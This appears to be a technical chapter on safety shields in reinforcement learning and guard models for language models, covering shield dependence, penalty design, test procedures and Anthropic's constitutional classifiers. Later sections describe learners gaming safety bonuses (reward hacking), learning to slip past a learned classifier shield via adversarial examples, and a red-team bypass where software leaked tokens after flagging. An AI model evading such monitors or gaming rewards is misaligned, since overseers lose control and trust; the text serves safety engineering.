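The tasks are small, with between 37 and 5,976 states according to the appendix of the 2022 preprint by Carr, Junges and colleagues. A program called a *state estimator* keeps a list of every state the agent could be in, given what it has observed so far. The shield allows a move only if the agent would stay safe whichever state on the list it is in.

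The main results come from REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that updates the policy after whole episodes. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes. Some kept the shield throughout, and some never had one. For the others, the experimenters began withdrawing it after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or gradually. In the gradual switch-off, the shield acted at each step with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0, so it let through more and more unsafe moves, with their real consequences. Both groups kept learning after the withdrawal began.

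| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

These numbers are averages over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode. The claim in the abstract is too strong for the sudden switch-off. All 1,867 violations must have happened in the 4,000 episodes after the shield was switched off, so almost half of those episodes ended in one. Even so, these agents had about half as many violations as the agents that never had a shield. The gradual switch-off worked far better, although Carr and colleagues say that it doesn't prevent violations completely. The low count during training is also partly due to the shield, which was still acting on many steps.

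### Why the two results differ

The *Snake* study found that shielded training made the unshielded policy less safe. In the grid tasks, starting behind a shield made it safer. The conditions differed in several ways that could explain this:

| | *Snake* | Grid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can see | The map, both snakes and the apples | Only part of the situation |
| Learning method | Deep Q-learning | REINFORCE |
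| Time behind the shield | All of training | The first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, then none or less and less |
| Learning after the shield is off | None | Thousands of episodes |
| Feedback about blocked actions | None, or −100 for each | None while the shield acts, then real violations |
| Agent that never had a shield | Strong (870 wins in 1,000) | Weak (violations in 63% of training episodes) |

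The most important difference is probably that the grid agents could keep learning over thousands of episodes without the shield. A snake that had learned the wrong thing about a dangerous turn had no chance to correct it before the test.

The unshielded agents also performed very differently across environments. In Obstacle, a random policy without a shield crashes after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one lasts about 47 steps and reaches the goal. An unshielded learner therefore rarely learns the goal's value. In Avoid, unshielded agents learned to hide in a corner. When a shield lets an agent reach the goal early, the agent later has a reward to lose. The unshielded snake had no such difficulty, so the shield could help it less.

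Another difference is that the agents received the state estimator's list as an input in the runs that Carr and colleagues plot for the switch-off. The list helps an agent tell safe situations from dangerous ones, and the agents still received it after the shield was switched off.

Neither study tried the obvious next experiment, which is to withdraw the shield gradually from the *Snake* agents while they continue learning. The results so far suggest that a policy taken straight from shielded training is likely to rely on the shield, and that further training in which unsafe actions have consequences can reduce that reliance. This further training causes violations, so it should be done in a simulator.

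Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) found similar results in a larger comparison, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents with an on-policy and an off-policy method and several kinds of run time assurance, then tested every final policy 100 times, with the assurance system on and off. They conclude that training with such a system always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it.

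### Teaching the policy to do without the shield

A designer may want to remove a shield because it needs too much information or computation. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) use a control barrier function as a shield to keep a team of robots from colliding. The shield needs the position and proposed action of every robot. With 20 robots, it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available. Doubling the team to 40 raises the number of pairs it has to check from 190 to 780.

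Simply switching this shield off was disastrous. A policy that had trained behind it with the off-policy method SAC collided in 98% of episodes without it. Gadipudi and colleagues name two causes: the learner overrated unsafe proposals that the shield had corrected, and the training data contained no states close to a collision. They address both:

1. The policy learns only from the actions the shield executed, so it never has to estimate the value of an unsafe proposal.
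2. A program makes up situations in which robots are close to each other or to a wall and moving towards it. It asks the shield what it would do there and trains the policy to copy the answer. No robot executes these actions, so nothing can crash.

They also prove how much a small copying error matters. In the earlier example of a drone and a wall, h was the distance to the wall minus a margin of 2 metres, and the shield limited the speed towards the wall to 0.5·h. Suppose the policy has learned this limit imperfectly and exceeds it by at most 0.2 metres per second. The drone can then enter the margin by at most

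0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 metres,

however long it flies. The reason is that the allowed speed falls as the drone gets closer, so the errors do not add up. The result assumes that the drone can change its speed instantly and that the error stays below 0.2 in every state it visits. Low error on made-up situations is useful only if they resemble the ones the drone will meet.

The tests used three layouts and two kinds of robot motion, with three training runs for each combination. Policies given information only about the robot's surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. At 95% confidence, their collision rate could still be as high as about 0.17% overall, or 1% in any one of the six settings. Policies given information about the whole scene had collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded layout.

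Gadipudi and colleagues compared their own method with the one from *CBF-RL* (2025), which trains a policy behind a barrier-function shield and adds a reward for safe behaviour. After this training, a humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a shield. In the comparison, the *CBF-RL* method had collisions in at most 4% of episodes with one robot, but in 3% to 67% with three. A method that works for one robot may therefore fail for a team, although Gadipudi and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. Hamilton and colleagues re-examined safe learning methods and found that almost all their claimed advantages disappeared under equal conditions. Some studies had tuned only their own method, and others had given the rival method harder starting positions.

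Other recent work keeps the shield after training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that a shield's guarantee covers the corrected action, so a policy trained with the shield does not inherit the guarantee. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same shield during and after training, and treats the policy's reliance on it as a benefit because the policy learns which manoeuvres the shield will not correct. Keeping the shield seems the better choice when it is fast and dependable.

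### A test procedure

The following procedure works for most shielded learners:

1. Train several policies from different random seeds. Hamilton and colleagues used ten and regard five as the minimum. Include policies trained without a shield, with the same starting states and the same effort spent on tuning.
2. Freeze each policy, so that it can't learn during the test.
3. In a simulator, run every policy with the shield on and off, from the same starting states and with the same random events.
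4. Repeat the test from states close to a hazard, which ordinary runs may rarely reach.
5. Run the complete system with the shield on, on the computer it will use in practice.

A comparison with and without the shield should change only one thing at a time. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that performance on three control tasks dropped without run time assurance, but its test disabled the override and the penalty together, so the results don't show which one mattered.

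Pairing the runs in step 3 also shows whether the shield ever does harm. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tests a shield for robots controlled by neural networks. In one set of 210 pairs, the shield raised the share of safe episodes from 65.7% to 91.4%. It made 55 unsafe episodes safe and one safe episode unsafe. Comparing only the averages would have hidden the episode that became unsafe. For some tasks, the shield also computed its answers in the reference run but did not act on them, so any side effects of the computation were the same in both runs.

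### What the measurements can and cannot show

Counting violations with the shield on tests the shield and everything it depends on, such as the environment model and the sensors, but measures almost nothing about the policy. If the simulator uses the shield's own model, the test can't detect errors in that model, so a count of zero mainly confirms that the software works.

**Counting violations with the shield off** tests the policy directly, and the engineer should do this only in simulation. Plotting the violations over training is more useful than reporting a total. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), an unshielded learner's cumulative violations levelled off during training, which shows that the later policies rarely broke the rule. The test covers only the situations in the simulator, and a few episodes can't demonstrate a low accident rate. To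 show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 1,000 ends in a crash, the drone needs about 3,000 simulated flights without a crash.

The **intervention rate** is the share of steps on which the shield corrects the policy. If it falls during training, the policy may have learned to avoid unsafe proposals, or it may be staying in states where they don't arise instead of doing the task, so the rate needs to be read together with the task reward. A rate that stays high is a clear warning that the policy still relies on the shield. In the pendulum experiments described earlier, one agent never broke the safety rule but still needed the shield on 28% of its steps.

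The number of test flights with interventions also gives an upper bound on the danger of removing a post-shield, without actually removing it. If the finished policy receives no information from the shield, then on a flight without interventions the drone does exactly what it would have done alone. Suppose the shield intervenes on 3 of 1,000 test flights and none of the 1,000 ends in a crash. Without the shield, at most those 3 could have crashed, so the crash rate under the same conditions would be below about 0.9% at 95% confidence. The number gives no lower bound, since many of the corrected proposals might have done no harm. A pre-shield produces no visible interventions, so the engineer has to log which action the policy would have picked from the full list.

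**Task reward** shows how much the shield reduces performance on the task, but not whether the agent is safe. The agent that slid into lava still earned a reasonable reward. Breaking the safety rule can even increase the reward. In the Refuel task, when episodes were very short, an unshielded agent did better than a shielded one by risking an empty battery, while the shielded agent turned back to recharge and ran out of time.

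An engineer can find **blocked safe actions** by testing blocked actions in a simulator. The engineer restarts it many times from the moment of the intervention, each time executing the blocked action and then behaving as safely as possible. A single harmless run is weak evidence, since an action with a 10% risk does no harm nine times out of ten. A quicker check is to put the shield in front of policies of known quality. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) did this with a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets. The shield let a strong policy work without unnecessary corrections and was also tested on a weak policy that had never learned that sweets can fall out. This check finds a shield that is far too strict, but it can miss false alarms in situations that the strong policy never enters.

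**Missed deadlines** are steps on which the shield's answer comes too late. Many simulators pause while the shield computes, so they never record a missed deadline. The test therefore has to run in real time and include the most crowded situations, because the slowest answer can take much longer than the average. The engineer should also record what the system did while the answer was late. A late answer is harmless if the robot waits, but if the system executes the proposed action unchecked, the shield gives no protection on that step, and a policy that relies on the shield is most dangerous on such steps.

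### When a shield may be removed

If a violation could injure someone or destroy expensive equipment, the shield should stay. Test runs can't replace a guarantee, and even the policies that did best without a shield were tested in only a few layouts. Carr and colleagues describe a milder case, where the shield is too strict and a violation would be "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

Removing the shield is then reasonable if it has first been withdrawn gradually in simulation, and if several independently trained policies pass the test with the shield off, including from starts close to a hazard. The case for removal is much stronger with a separate argument for the policy's safety, such as a bound like the one for the drone and the wall, or a formal analysis of the network. Carr and colleagues point out that such an analysis may be simpler without a shield, because it has to cover only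 the policy.

Relaxing the shield is often enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* suggests raising the risk limit when the agent stops making progress and restoring the old limit as soon as it moves on. An agent may be stuck because every way forward is risky, so the relaxed limit also needs an upper bound. The paper also suggests shielding only the few states in which a wrong decision can lead to harm, which saves computing time.

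If an engineer removes the shield because it interferes too much, it can still run in the background without changing the policy's outputs. The operator can then log how often it would have intervened. A sudden rise indicates that the policy has entered situations its tests did not cover. If the shield is too slow or needs data that the deployed robots don't have, the engineer can instead record the flights and run the shield on the recordings afterwards.

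## How feedback from the shield can teach the wrong thing

An intervention penalty lowers the learner's reward, but it doesn't have to change what a well-trained learner does. Suppose the shield is exact and never changes, and the learner can directly propose any action that the shield might use as a replacement. The learner pays a penalty only for blocked proposals. The best executed behaviour is then the same with the penalty as without it, however large the penalty is:

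1. Take any policy and build a second one that directly proposes whatever the shield would have executed. Both policies lead to the same executed actions, so they earn the same task reward.
2. The second policy never pays a penalty, because the shield has nothing to block.
3. A penalty can't raise any policy's return, so the highest return with the penalty is no higher than without it. Applying step 1 to the best unpenalised policy gives a policy that reaches this return.
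4. A policy that makes blocked proposals in situations it actually reaches earns less than its counterpart from step 1, so it can't be optimal.

In the steering example, the largest safe angle is +10°. If the learner proposes +24°, the shield changes it to +10° and the learner receives a penalty. Proposing +10° would have given the same angle without the penalty.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves a related result, that without penalties the best achievable return is the same whether the designer treats the projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The proof also translates between policies by choosing, for each safe action, a proposal that the shield maps to it. The paper adds that a penalty changes the learner's objective. It does so for every policy that makes blocked proposals, but it does not change the maximum.

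A penalty also doesn't change which behaviour is best under a shield that sometimes blocks safe actions, although a better safe behaviour may exist. Problems arise when the shield changes, when the learner can't propose the right action, or when training doesn't find the optimum.

### Replacements the learner cannot propose

Suppose the car has five steering settings, 10° apart, and the safe range now ends at +15°. If the learner proposes +20°, the shield changes it to +15°. The learner has no +15° setting, so it can steer at that angle only by proposing +20° and being corrected. If +15° earns a reward of 5 and +10° earns 4, any penalty above 1 for a blocked proposal teaches the learner to choose +10°, even though +15° is safe and earns more.

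The delivery drone has the same problem in cell 4A, where the shield can land the drone but the learner can only propose directions. The learner gets a penalty for every proposal there, so it will avoid cells from which the drone might have to land, even if landing is harmless.

The designer can find such cases before training by comparing the shield's replacement actions with the learner's list of actions. The simplest fix is to add the missing actions, such as "land". Otherwise, the shield should not penalize the learner when none of the learner's available actions was permitted.

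### Noisy policies keep too far from the boundary

Many learners use a policy that draws each action from a bell curve. Such a policy can't reproduce the actions the shield executes, because a bell curve has no sharp cutoff. If the curve's mean is at the safety limit of +10°, half of the policy's proposals are unsafe.

Suppose the car earns 1 for every degree it steers to the right, up to the shield's limit of +10°. With a constant penalty p, the learner chooses the mean of its proposals a to maximise

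```
average of min(a, 10)  −  p · (probability that a > 10)
```

The best mean depends on the penalty and on the noise:

| Penalty | Standard deviation of the proposals | Best mean proposal | Average executed angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3° | Far beyond +10° | About 10° |
| 10 | 3° | 7.1° | 6.8° |
| 100 | 3° | 3.2° | 3.1° |
| 10 | 0.3° | 9.3° | 9.3° |

With the larger penalty, the car gives up more than two thirds of the reward to avoid proposals that the shield would have corrected anyway.

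*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* provides some evidence for this. In its "seeker" task, a point has to take the shortest path to a goal past obstacles, so the best path runs close to the unsafe region. Even the best of four penalty weights slightly lowered the performance of A2C, an algorithm that uses noisy policies. But penalties helped A2C a lot on a pendulum and a quadrotor, where the best behaviour lies well inside the safe set.

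The paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of weighing safety against the task and to how well A2C already did without a penalty, rather than to noise. Another of its results also suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. When training used a term that penalises only an unsafe mean, and not random overshoots, performance in the seeker task still fell slightly.

An overcautious learner triggers few interventions, but its executed actions stop well short of the shield's limit, and its task reward falls as the penalty rises. The designer can reduce the noise late in training or lower the penalty. Trying several penalty weights is worthwhile even when safety and the task agree. On the pendulum, large reward penalties sometimes hurt performance considerably, though probably not through overcaution, since the target position is at the centre of the safe set.

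### Replacements that earn reward

A penalty that is too small can instead leave the learner relying on the shield. If the shield's replacements do the task well, the learner gains little by finding those actions itself. In theory any positive penalty is enough to teach it to do so, but a real training run may stop long before such a small gain has any effect.

*Safety Filtering While Training* shows both problems in one experiment. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight, but its position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so it could not follow the whole path. The shield projected each unsafe command to a nearby safe one, and the penalty was the squared size of the correction times a weight. For each weight, the experimenters trained controllers with PPO from five random seeds, then tested them from 100 starting points. The highest possible return was 250.

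| Penalty weight | Return with the shield | Return without the shield | Rate of change of the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

With the shield on, the controllers trained at weights of 0.1 and 10 looked equally good. Without it, the first group could hardly fly the figure because they had learned to send commands that worked only after the shield corrected them. The third and fourth groups kept their return, though results in the third varied widely. All the controllers broke the limits without the shield.

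At a weight of 100, the return with the shield was about 12 points below the best. This is consistent with excessive caution, but the difference is smaller than the reported spread of about 14 points. In tests on a real drone, raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered the return from 316.1 to 305.5, out of a possible 375. This drop is much larger than the spread over the five flights, which was below 1.5 points. Larger weights also made the commands smoother, which may justify a slightly lower return when the hardware wears out.

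If the shield will always be on, a weight of 1 seems the best choice in this experiment. If it may fail or respond late, I would choose 10, although that loses about 3 points in the simulation. Frequent interventions alongside a high task reward are the warning sign.

If task rewards are positive, the designer can also withhold them on steps that the shield corrects, or have the shield substitute an action that earns little reward, such as braking. Neither is certain to work. The penalties in the *Snake* experiments reduced the learner's reliance on the shield but didn't remove it.

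### Penalties that spread to safe actions

In a neural network, a penalty for +12° also lowers the estimates for similar angles such as +9°, which doesn't happen in a Q-table. Suppose this effect shrinks with the distance d between two angles as exp(−d²/50). A penalty that lowers the estimate for +12° by 1 lowers the estimate for +9° by 0.84, although +9° is safe. The estimate for 0° drops by only 0.06.

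Experience with +9° would correct the error, but the learner now rarely proposes that angle because it estimates the angle's value as low. The learner acts cautiously, much as a noisy policy does, but reducing the noise doesn't fix the problem and may make it worse by reducing exploration.

An engineer can detect the spread by comparing the network's estimates for safe actions near the boundary with the returns those actions earn in a simulator. If the estimates are clearly too low only near the boundary, the penalties have probably spread. The learner then needs more practice with these actions, and the shield makes that practice safe. Giving the network the shield's current limit as an input also helps, because the network can then learn where the penalties stop.

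Another option is to train a separate network to predict future penalties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* introduces such a "penalty critic" for learners that train through the projection. This keeps the penalties from distorting the estimate of the task reward, but the penalty critic may overestimate the future penalties for safe actions.

The argument for this failure is based on how networks generalise, and I don't know of a shielding experiment that isolates it. The same smoothing can also be useful. Proposals beyond +10° all have the same true value, and the paper notes that an imperfect estimate may blur this plateau and so help the learner return to the safe range.

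### False alarms that outlast their correction

Suppose the drone's map shows a building in a cell that is actually free. The shield blocks the move into that cell, and the learner receives a penalty for proposing it. After an engineer corrects the map, the shield allows the move, but the learner's estimate of the move's value is still low.

Suppose a blocked move's table entry is −11, from a reward of −1 earned by the replacement move and a penalty of 10. The blocked move's true value is 4, and the best alternative is worth 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner must try the move 20 times before its entry exceeds 2. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.05 and four directions tries it on about 1.25% of its visits to the cell, so this takes about 1,600 visits. Without the penalty, the entry would have started at −1 and needed nine tries, or about 720 visits, so the penalty more than doubles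 the delay. A learner that has stopped exploring never recovers in either case.

False alarms are common enough that penalising a learner for them can teach it the wrong thing. Krasowski and colleagues define a provably safe check as one that never accepts an unsafe action but may reject safe ones. Shperberg and colleagues suggest saving memory by storing known mistakes in a *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure that matches every stored entry but sometimes also matches entries that were never added. A shield built on it would block some safe actions at random. A shield that starts out strict and loosens as it collects data would raise many false alarms early on, which is a good reason not to penalise interventions until it has stabilised.

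If the learner never proposes an action that the corrected shield allows, it may still be avoiding that action because of past mistaken penalties. If the log records interventions and penalties separately, the engineer can remove the mistaken penalties and retrain an off-policy learner on the corrected records. An on-policy learner needs new experience, for instance from a simulator that often starts in the affected situations. The arithmetic suggests that this failure can happen, but I can't cite an experiment showing how long such aversions last in a neural network.

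### Penalties that come long before the harm

Because a shield acts early, its penalty may come many steps before the harm would occur. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and only the last state is harmful, so the mistake is entering the chain. A shield blocks that first move, so the learner never sees the rest of the chain.

The learner can struggle to generalise from the shield's penalty because it has to infer the shield's boundary from situations with no visible danger. A snake about to hit another snake is in obvious danger, but the turn that led there may have looked much like a harmless one.

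Early penalties can also be far too large. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 100 and happens 20 steps after the mistake. With a discount factor of 0.9, that penalty is discounted to 100 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 at the time of the mistake. A shield that immediately applies the full 100 therefore penalizes the mistake about eight times too heavily. If the action leads to a crash only one time in 50, the penalty is about 400 times too large. The excess wouldn't matter under the ideal conditions at the start of this section, but it makes a noisy policy or a neural network stay even further from the boundary.

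To check for this problem, an engineer can sort the interventions by how many steps before the possible harm they occur. If those closest to the harm disappear during training and the earlier ones don't, the learner probably recognizes only the visible dangers. It may need extra inputs, such as the history of the water tank's valve or the number of steps left before harm becomes unavoidable. Scaling the penalty by risk and delay keeps it from being too large. In a simulator, the engineer can also execute some of the blocked actions and let the learner see what happens.

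The *Snake* experiments didn't test whether an early penalty is harder to learn from, so for now the idea rests on argument.

### Rewards for safe behaviour

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a shield could also give extra rewards for actions that maintain safety with high probability. Such rewards change the task much more easily than penalties do, because the learner can keep collecting them for as long as it stays safe.

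Suppose the learner receives a bonus of 0.2 for every safe step, the discount factor is 0.99, and reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode. A learner that waits forever in a safe place collects

0.2 + 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99² + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20.

That is twice the value of reaching the goal. If the learner first takes n safe steps and then reaches the goal, its return is

20 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 10 × 0.99ⁿ = 20 − 10 × 0.99ⁿ.

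The return grows with n, so every detour increases it. After 100 steps of delay, it is about 16.3. A time limit doesn't solve the problem. If the episode ends after 50 steps, waiting throughout earns only 7.9, but taking 49 safe steps and then reaching the goal earns about 13.9, so the drone would circle until just before the deadline.

Krasowski and colleagues warn that safety rewards can fail through *reward hacking*, where the learner earns a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend, and this is a simple case of it. They also warn of *goal misgeneralisation*, where the learner acts safely but ignores the task.

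In this example, waiting is better than going straight to the goal only if the bonus is above 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.999, that threshold would drop to 0.01. A bonus of 0.2 for permitted proposals is the same as adding 0.2 to the reward on every step and subtracting 0.2 for each blocked proposal. The constant addition causes the problem because it rewards the learner for making the episode longer. To discourage blocked proposals, a designer can remove the constant addition and keep the penalty.

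Long episodes with a high total reward but few completed tasks are a clear sign that the learner is collecting the bonus instead of finishing tasks. The engineer should log the bonus separately from the task reward, since the total doesn't show how much came from each.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Some designers want to reward progress towards safety, such as moving away from a building, because it gives the learner feedback before it reaches the goal. *Potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, does this without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

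```
F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

For the drone, Φ could be the distance to the nearest building, in cells. With γ = 0.99, moving from a distance of 2 to a distance of 3 gives a reward of 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. Moving back gives −1.02. The discounted total for the round trip is 0.97 − 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ −0.04, so the drone can't collect rewards by flying back and forth.

Over a longer path, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel:

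```
F(s₀, s₁) + γ · F(s₁, s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ · F(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) = γⁿ · Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)
```

If the episode ends in sₙ, the designer sets Φ(sₙ) to 0. If it never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards 0 as long as the potentials are bounded. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). This total is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

The cancellation requires the same discount factor as in the learner's return and a potential that depends only on the state. The potential must also stay fixed, so if it is computed from the shield's safety margin, updating the shield can break the cancellation. The final potential must be set to 0, which is easy to forget. Otherwise, a drone that ended its flight five cells from the nearest building would receive up to 5 in extra reward, regardless of where it was supposed to deliver its parcel.

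Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, even if that policy is unsafe. If flying north past the building was the best action despite a 5% risk of a crash, it is still the best action after shaping. Shaping can speed up learning, or slow it down if the potentials are misleading, but the shield still has to prevent the crash.

An intervention penalty doesn't fit the formula because it depends on the proposed action. It still preserves the best behaviour because the best policy never incurs it.

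### Learning against a learned shield

All these failures can occur even when the shield catches every dangerous action. A learned shield, such as a classifier trained on past accidents, misses some dangerous actions, and the learner can learn which ones.

Suppose there are 100 dangerous shortcuts, and each earns 5 more points of reward than the safe route as long as nothing goes wrong. The classifier catches 99 of them, and the learner loses 10 points whenever it proposes a blocked shortcut. As it explores, the learner comes to avoid the 99 penalized shortcuts and prefer the one the classifier misses. The classifier missed only 1% of the dangerous shortcuts in its test, but it may miss almost all of those the trained learner proposes. Accidents on the missed shortcut discourage the learner only if they happen often enough and reduce the reward enough.

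Removing the penalty for blocked actions isn't enough. When the shield blocks a shortcut, the learner gets only the reward for the replacement action, so a shortcut the shield misses still looks better to the learner. A shield computed from a wrong model has the same weakness wherever the model marks a dangerous action as safe.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the learner came to defeat a learned action filter by producing *adversarial examples*, inputs that a classifier misjudges.

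Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which a learner can get around corrections. It can choose proposals that don't trigger them, or it can steer towards states where they restrict it less. A driving program might learn to steer at angles that the classifier misjudges, or to prefer foggy roads on which the classifier misses more dangers. They then analyse which learning methods have an incentive to do this:

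- Methods that directly search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, have both incentives.
- Q-learning has neither if it updates the value of the executed action. At convergence, its policy is the best one for the task without any corrections.
- Sarsa, the on-policy relative of Q-learning, depends on a detail of its update. If the update takes the next action from the learner's own policy, it ignores the corrections too. If it uses the next executed action, the learner can have an incentive to seek less restricted states.

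The choice of algorithm and records can therefore remove the incentive to evade the shield. But a shield that always blocks some actions prevents Q-learning from getting the experience it needs to converge. A learner that ignores the shield can also still prefer a dangerous shortcut because of the reward the shortcut earns. If the classifier misses that shortcut, the learner will take it, even though it never learned to evade the shield.

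An engineer should retest the classifier on the latest policy's proposals, since results from older data may no longer apply. A falling intervention rate is an improvement only if violations don't rise. A cluster of proposals just below the blocking threshold, such as predicted risks around 0.29 when the threshold is 0.3, suggests that the learner has adapted to the classifier.

Retraining the classifier on its misses helps, but the learner can then find new ones. Engineers face the same problem when they train language models with feedback from a classifier. A second classifier, trained on different data and never used for blocking or feedback, can provide a more independent check. If the two start to classify actions differently, the engineer can stop training and examine those actions in a simulator.

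## Blocking and grading the outputs of language models

A language model produces text and, increasingly, *tool calls*, commands for other software, such as sending an email or placing an order. A *guard model* is a learned classifier that evaluates a language model's inputs or outputs. If it can stop an output, it is a post-shield. The language model's draft output is the proposed action, and whatever reaches the user or the tool is the executed action. Developers can also turn the guard model's classifications into rewards, much like the intervention penalty for the drone.

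### What carries over from control

The designer needed a formal rule and a model of how the water level could change to compute the water tank's shield. A chatbot's guard usually has neither. Its rule is a written policy, for example that the model may explain school chemistry but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals. No program can work out everything a reader might do with an answer, so the guard can only estimate whether an answer is safe, and there is no proof for a chatbot like the proof that the tank never overflows.

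People also disagree about what the policy should forbid, so a guard's score can depend on whose policy the test follows. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open guard models with a third label, "controversial", for text whose status depends on the policy. The report gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are really harmful with the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. A perfect guard scores 100. On a set of test prompts called Aegis, the largest model scored 91.4 when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 76.0 when it counted as safe. On another set, OpenAIMod, the corresponding scores were 68.8 and 81.3.

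A tool call, such as a command to delete a folder, may be what the user asked for or a disastrous mistake. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the harm in such cases depends on how the authority the agent uses relates to the authority the user granted, which can't be determined from the output alone. A guard for tool calls therefore also needs a record of what the user has permitted. Some rules for tool calls are exact, however. A short program can enforce "never pay more than $50 in one order" without a classifier, so it makes sense to write such rules wherever possible and leave the rest to a guard.

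Where a classifier is necessary, designers can use labelled data to estimate how reliable it is. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses such data to estimate the probability that an output is unsafe given the classifier's verdict, and allows the output only if that probability is below a limit set by the user. Suppose that 3 of 1,000 labelled outputs with the verdict "safe" are harmful. The estimated risk is 0.3%, but at 95% confidence it could be as high as about 0.9%. A cautious designer who uses the higher figure could allow these outputs under a limit of 1%, but would need a better classifier or more data to meet a limit of 0.5%. As with the drone's camera, the estimate applies only to outputs that resemble the labelled ones.

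### From draft to release

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a guard that Anthropic built for its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products should never be mixed. The question is harmless, but a good answer mentions toxic gases. The answer then goes through these steps:

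1. While Claude writes, a *linear probe* computes a score after every token (a word or part of a word). It multiplies numbers from inside the language model by learned weights and adds them up.
2. The system averages the recent scores, so a single alarming word doesn't stop the answer.
3. If the average stays below a threshold, the text goes out to the user. If it rises above the threshold, a second and larger classifier reads the question and the answer so far.
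4. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.
5. If the combined score is low enough, the answer continues. Otherwise the system refuses.

The scores are log-odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of harm, and higher scores mean more. Say the passage about toxic gases pushes the probe's score to 2, or 88%. The second classifier gives −3, or 5%, because the user was asking how to stay safe. The combined score is

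0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25,

which corresponds to 44%. With a final threshold of 0, the answer continues. With a stricter threshold of −1, the system would refuse a useful safety question. (The scores and thresholds in this example are invented.)

The probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses numbers the language model has already computed. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. But unlike the shields described so far, the probe depends on how the component works inside, so each new language model needs its own probe.

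Users usually see an answer while the model is still writing it, and the system can't take back text they have already read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, in which an output classifier scored the text at every token and stopped it as soon as the score crossed the threshold. The researchers also paid outside testers to look for weaknesses. One apparent success was due to a flaw in the surrounding software, which testing the classifier alone would not have revealed. The software had delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the text.

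Training a classifier to judge unfinished text is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one may go on to become harmful. Ordinary training would push the predicted probability of harm for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by the exponential of the classifier's score there. If the scores at three points in a harmful answer are −4, −4 and 3, the last one gets 99.8% of the weight. Rating the opening as harmless then adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer still adds a lot.

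A system can also hold back the whole answer until the check is complete. The user has to wait, but the system can then send a rewritten answer instead of a refusal. The rewrite also comes from a language model, so it needs the same check, and after a few failed attempts the system should send a prewritten refusal. The system should check a tool call in full before running it, because streaming the command wouldn't help the user and an action such as a payment may be impossible to reverse.

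### How many blocked outputs are really harmful

When harmful outputs are rare, most of the outputs a guard blocks are harmless, as with the learned shields described earlier. For example, if 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard blocks 95% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones, only about 9% of the outputs it blocks are harmful.

The false alarm rate and the rarity of harm both have a large effect on this share:

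| Share of outputs that are harmful | False alarm rate | Harmful outputs blocked per 100,000 | Harmless outputs blocked per 100,000 | Blocked outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |

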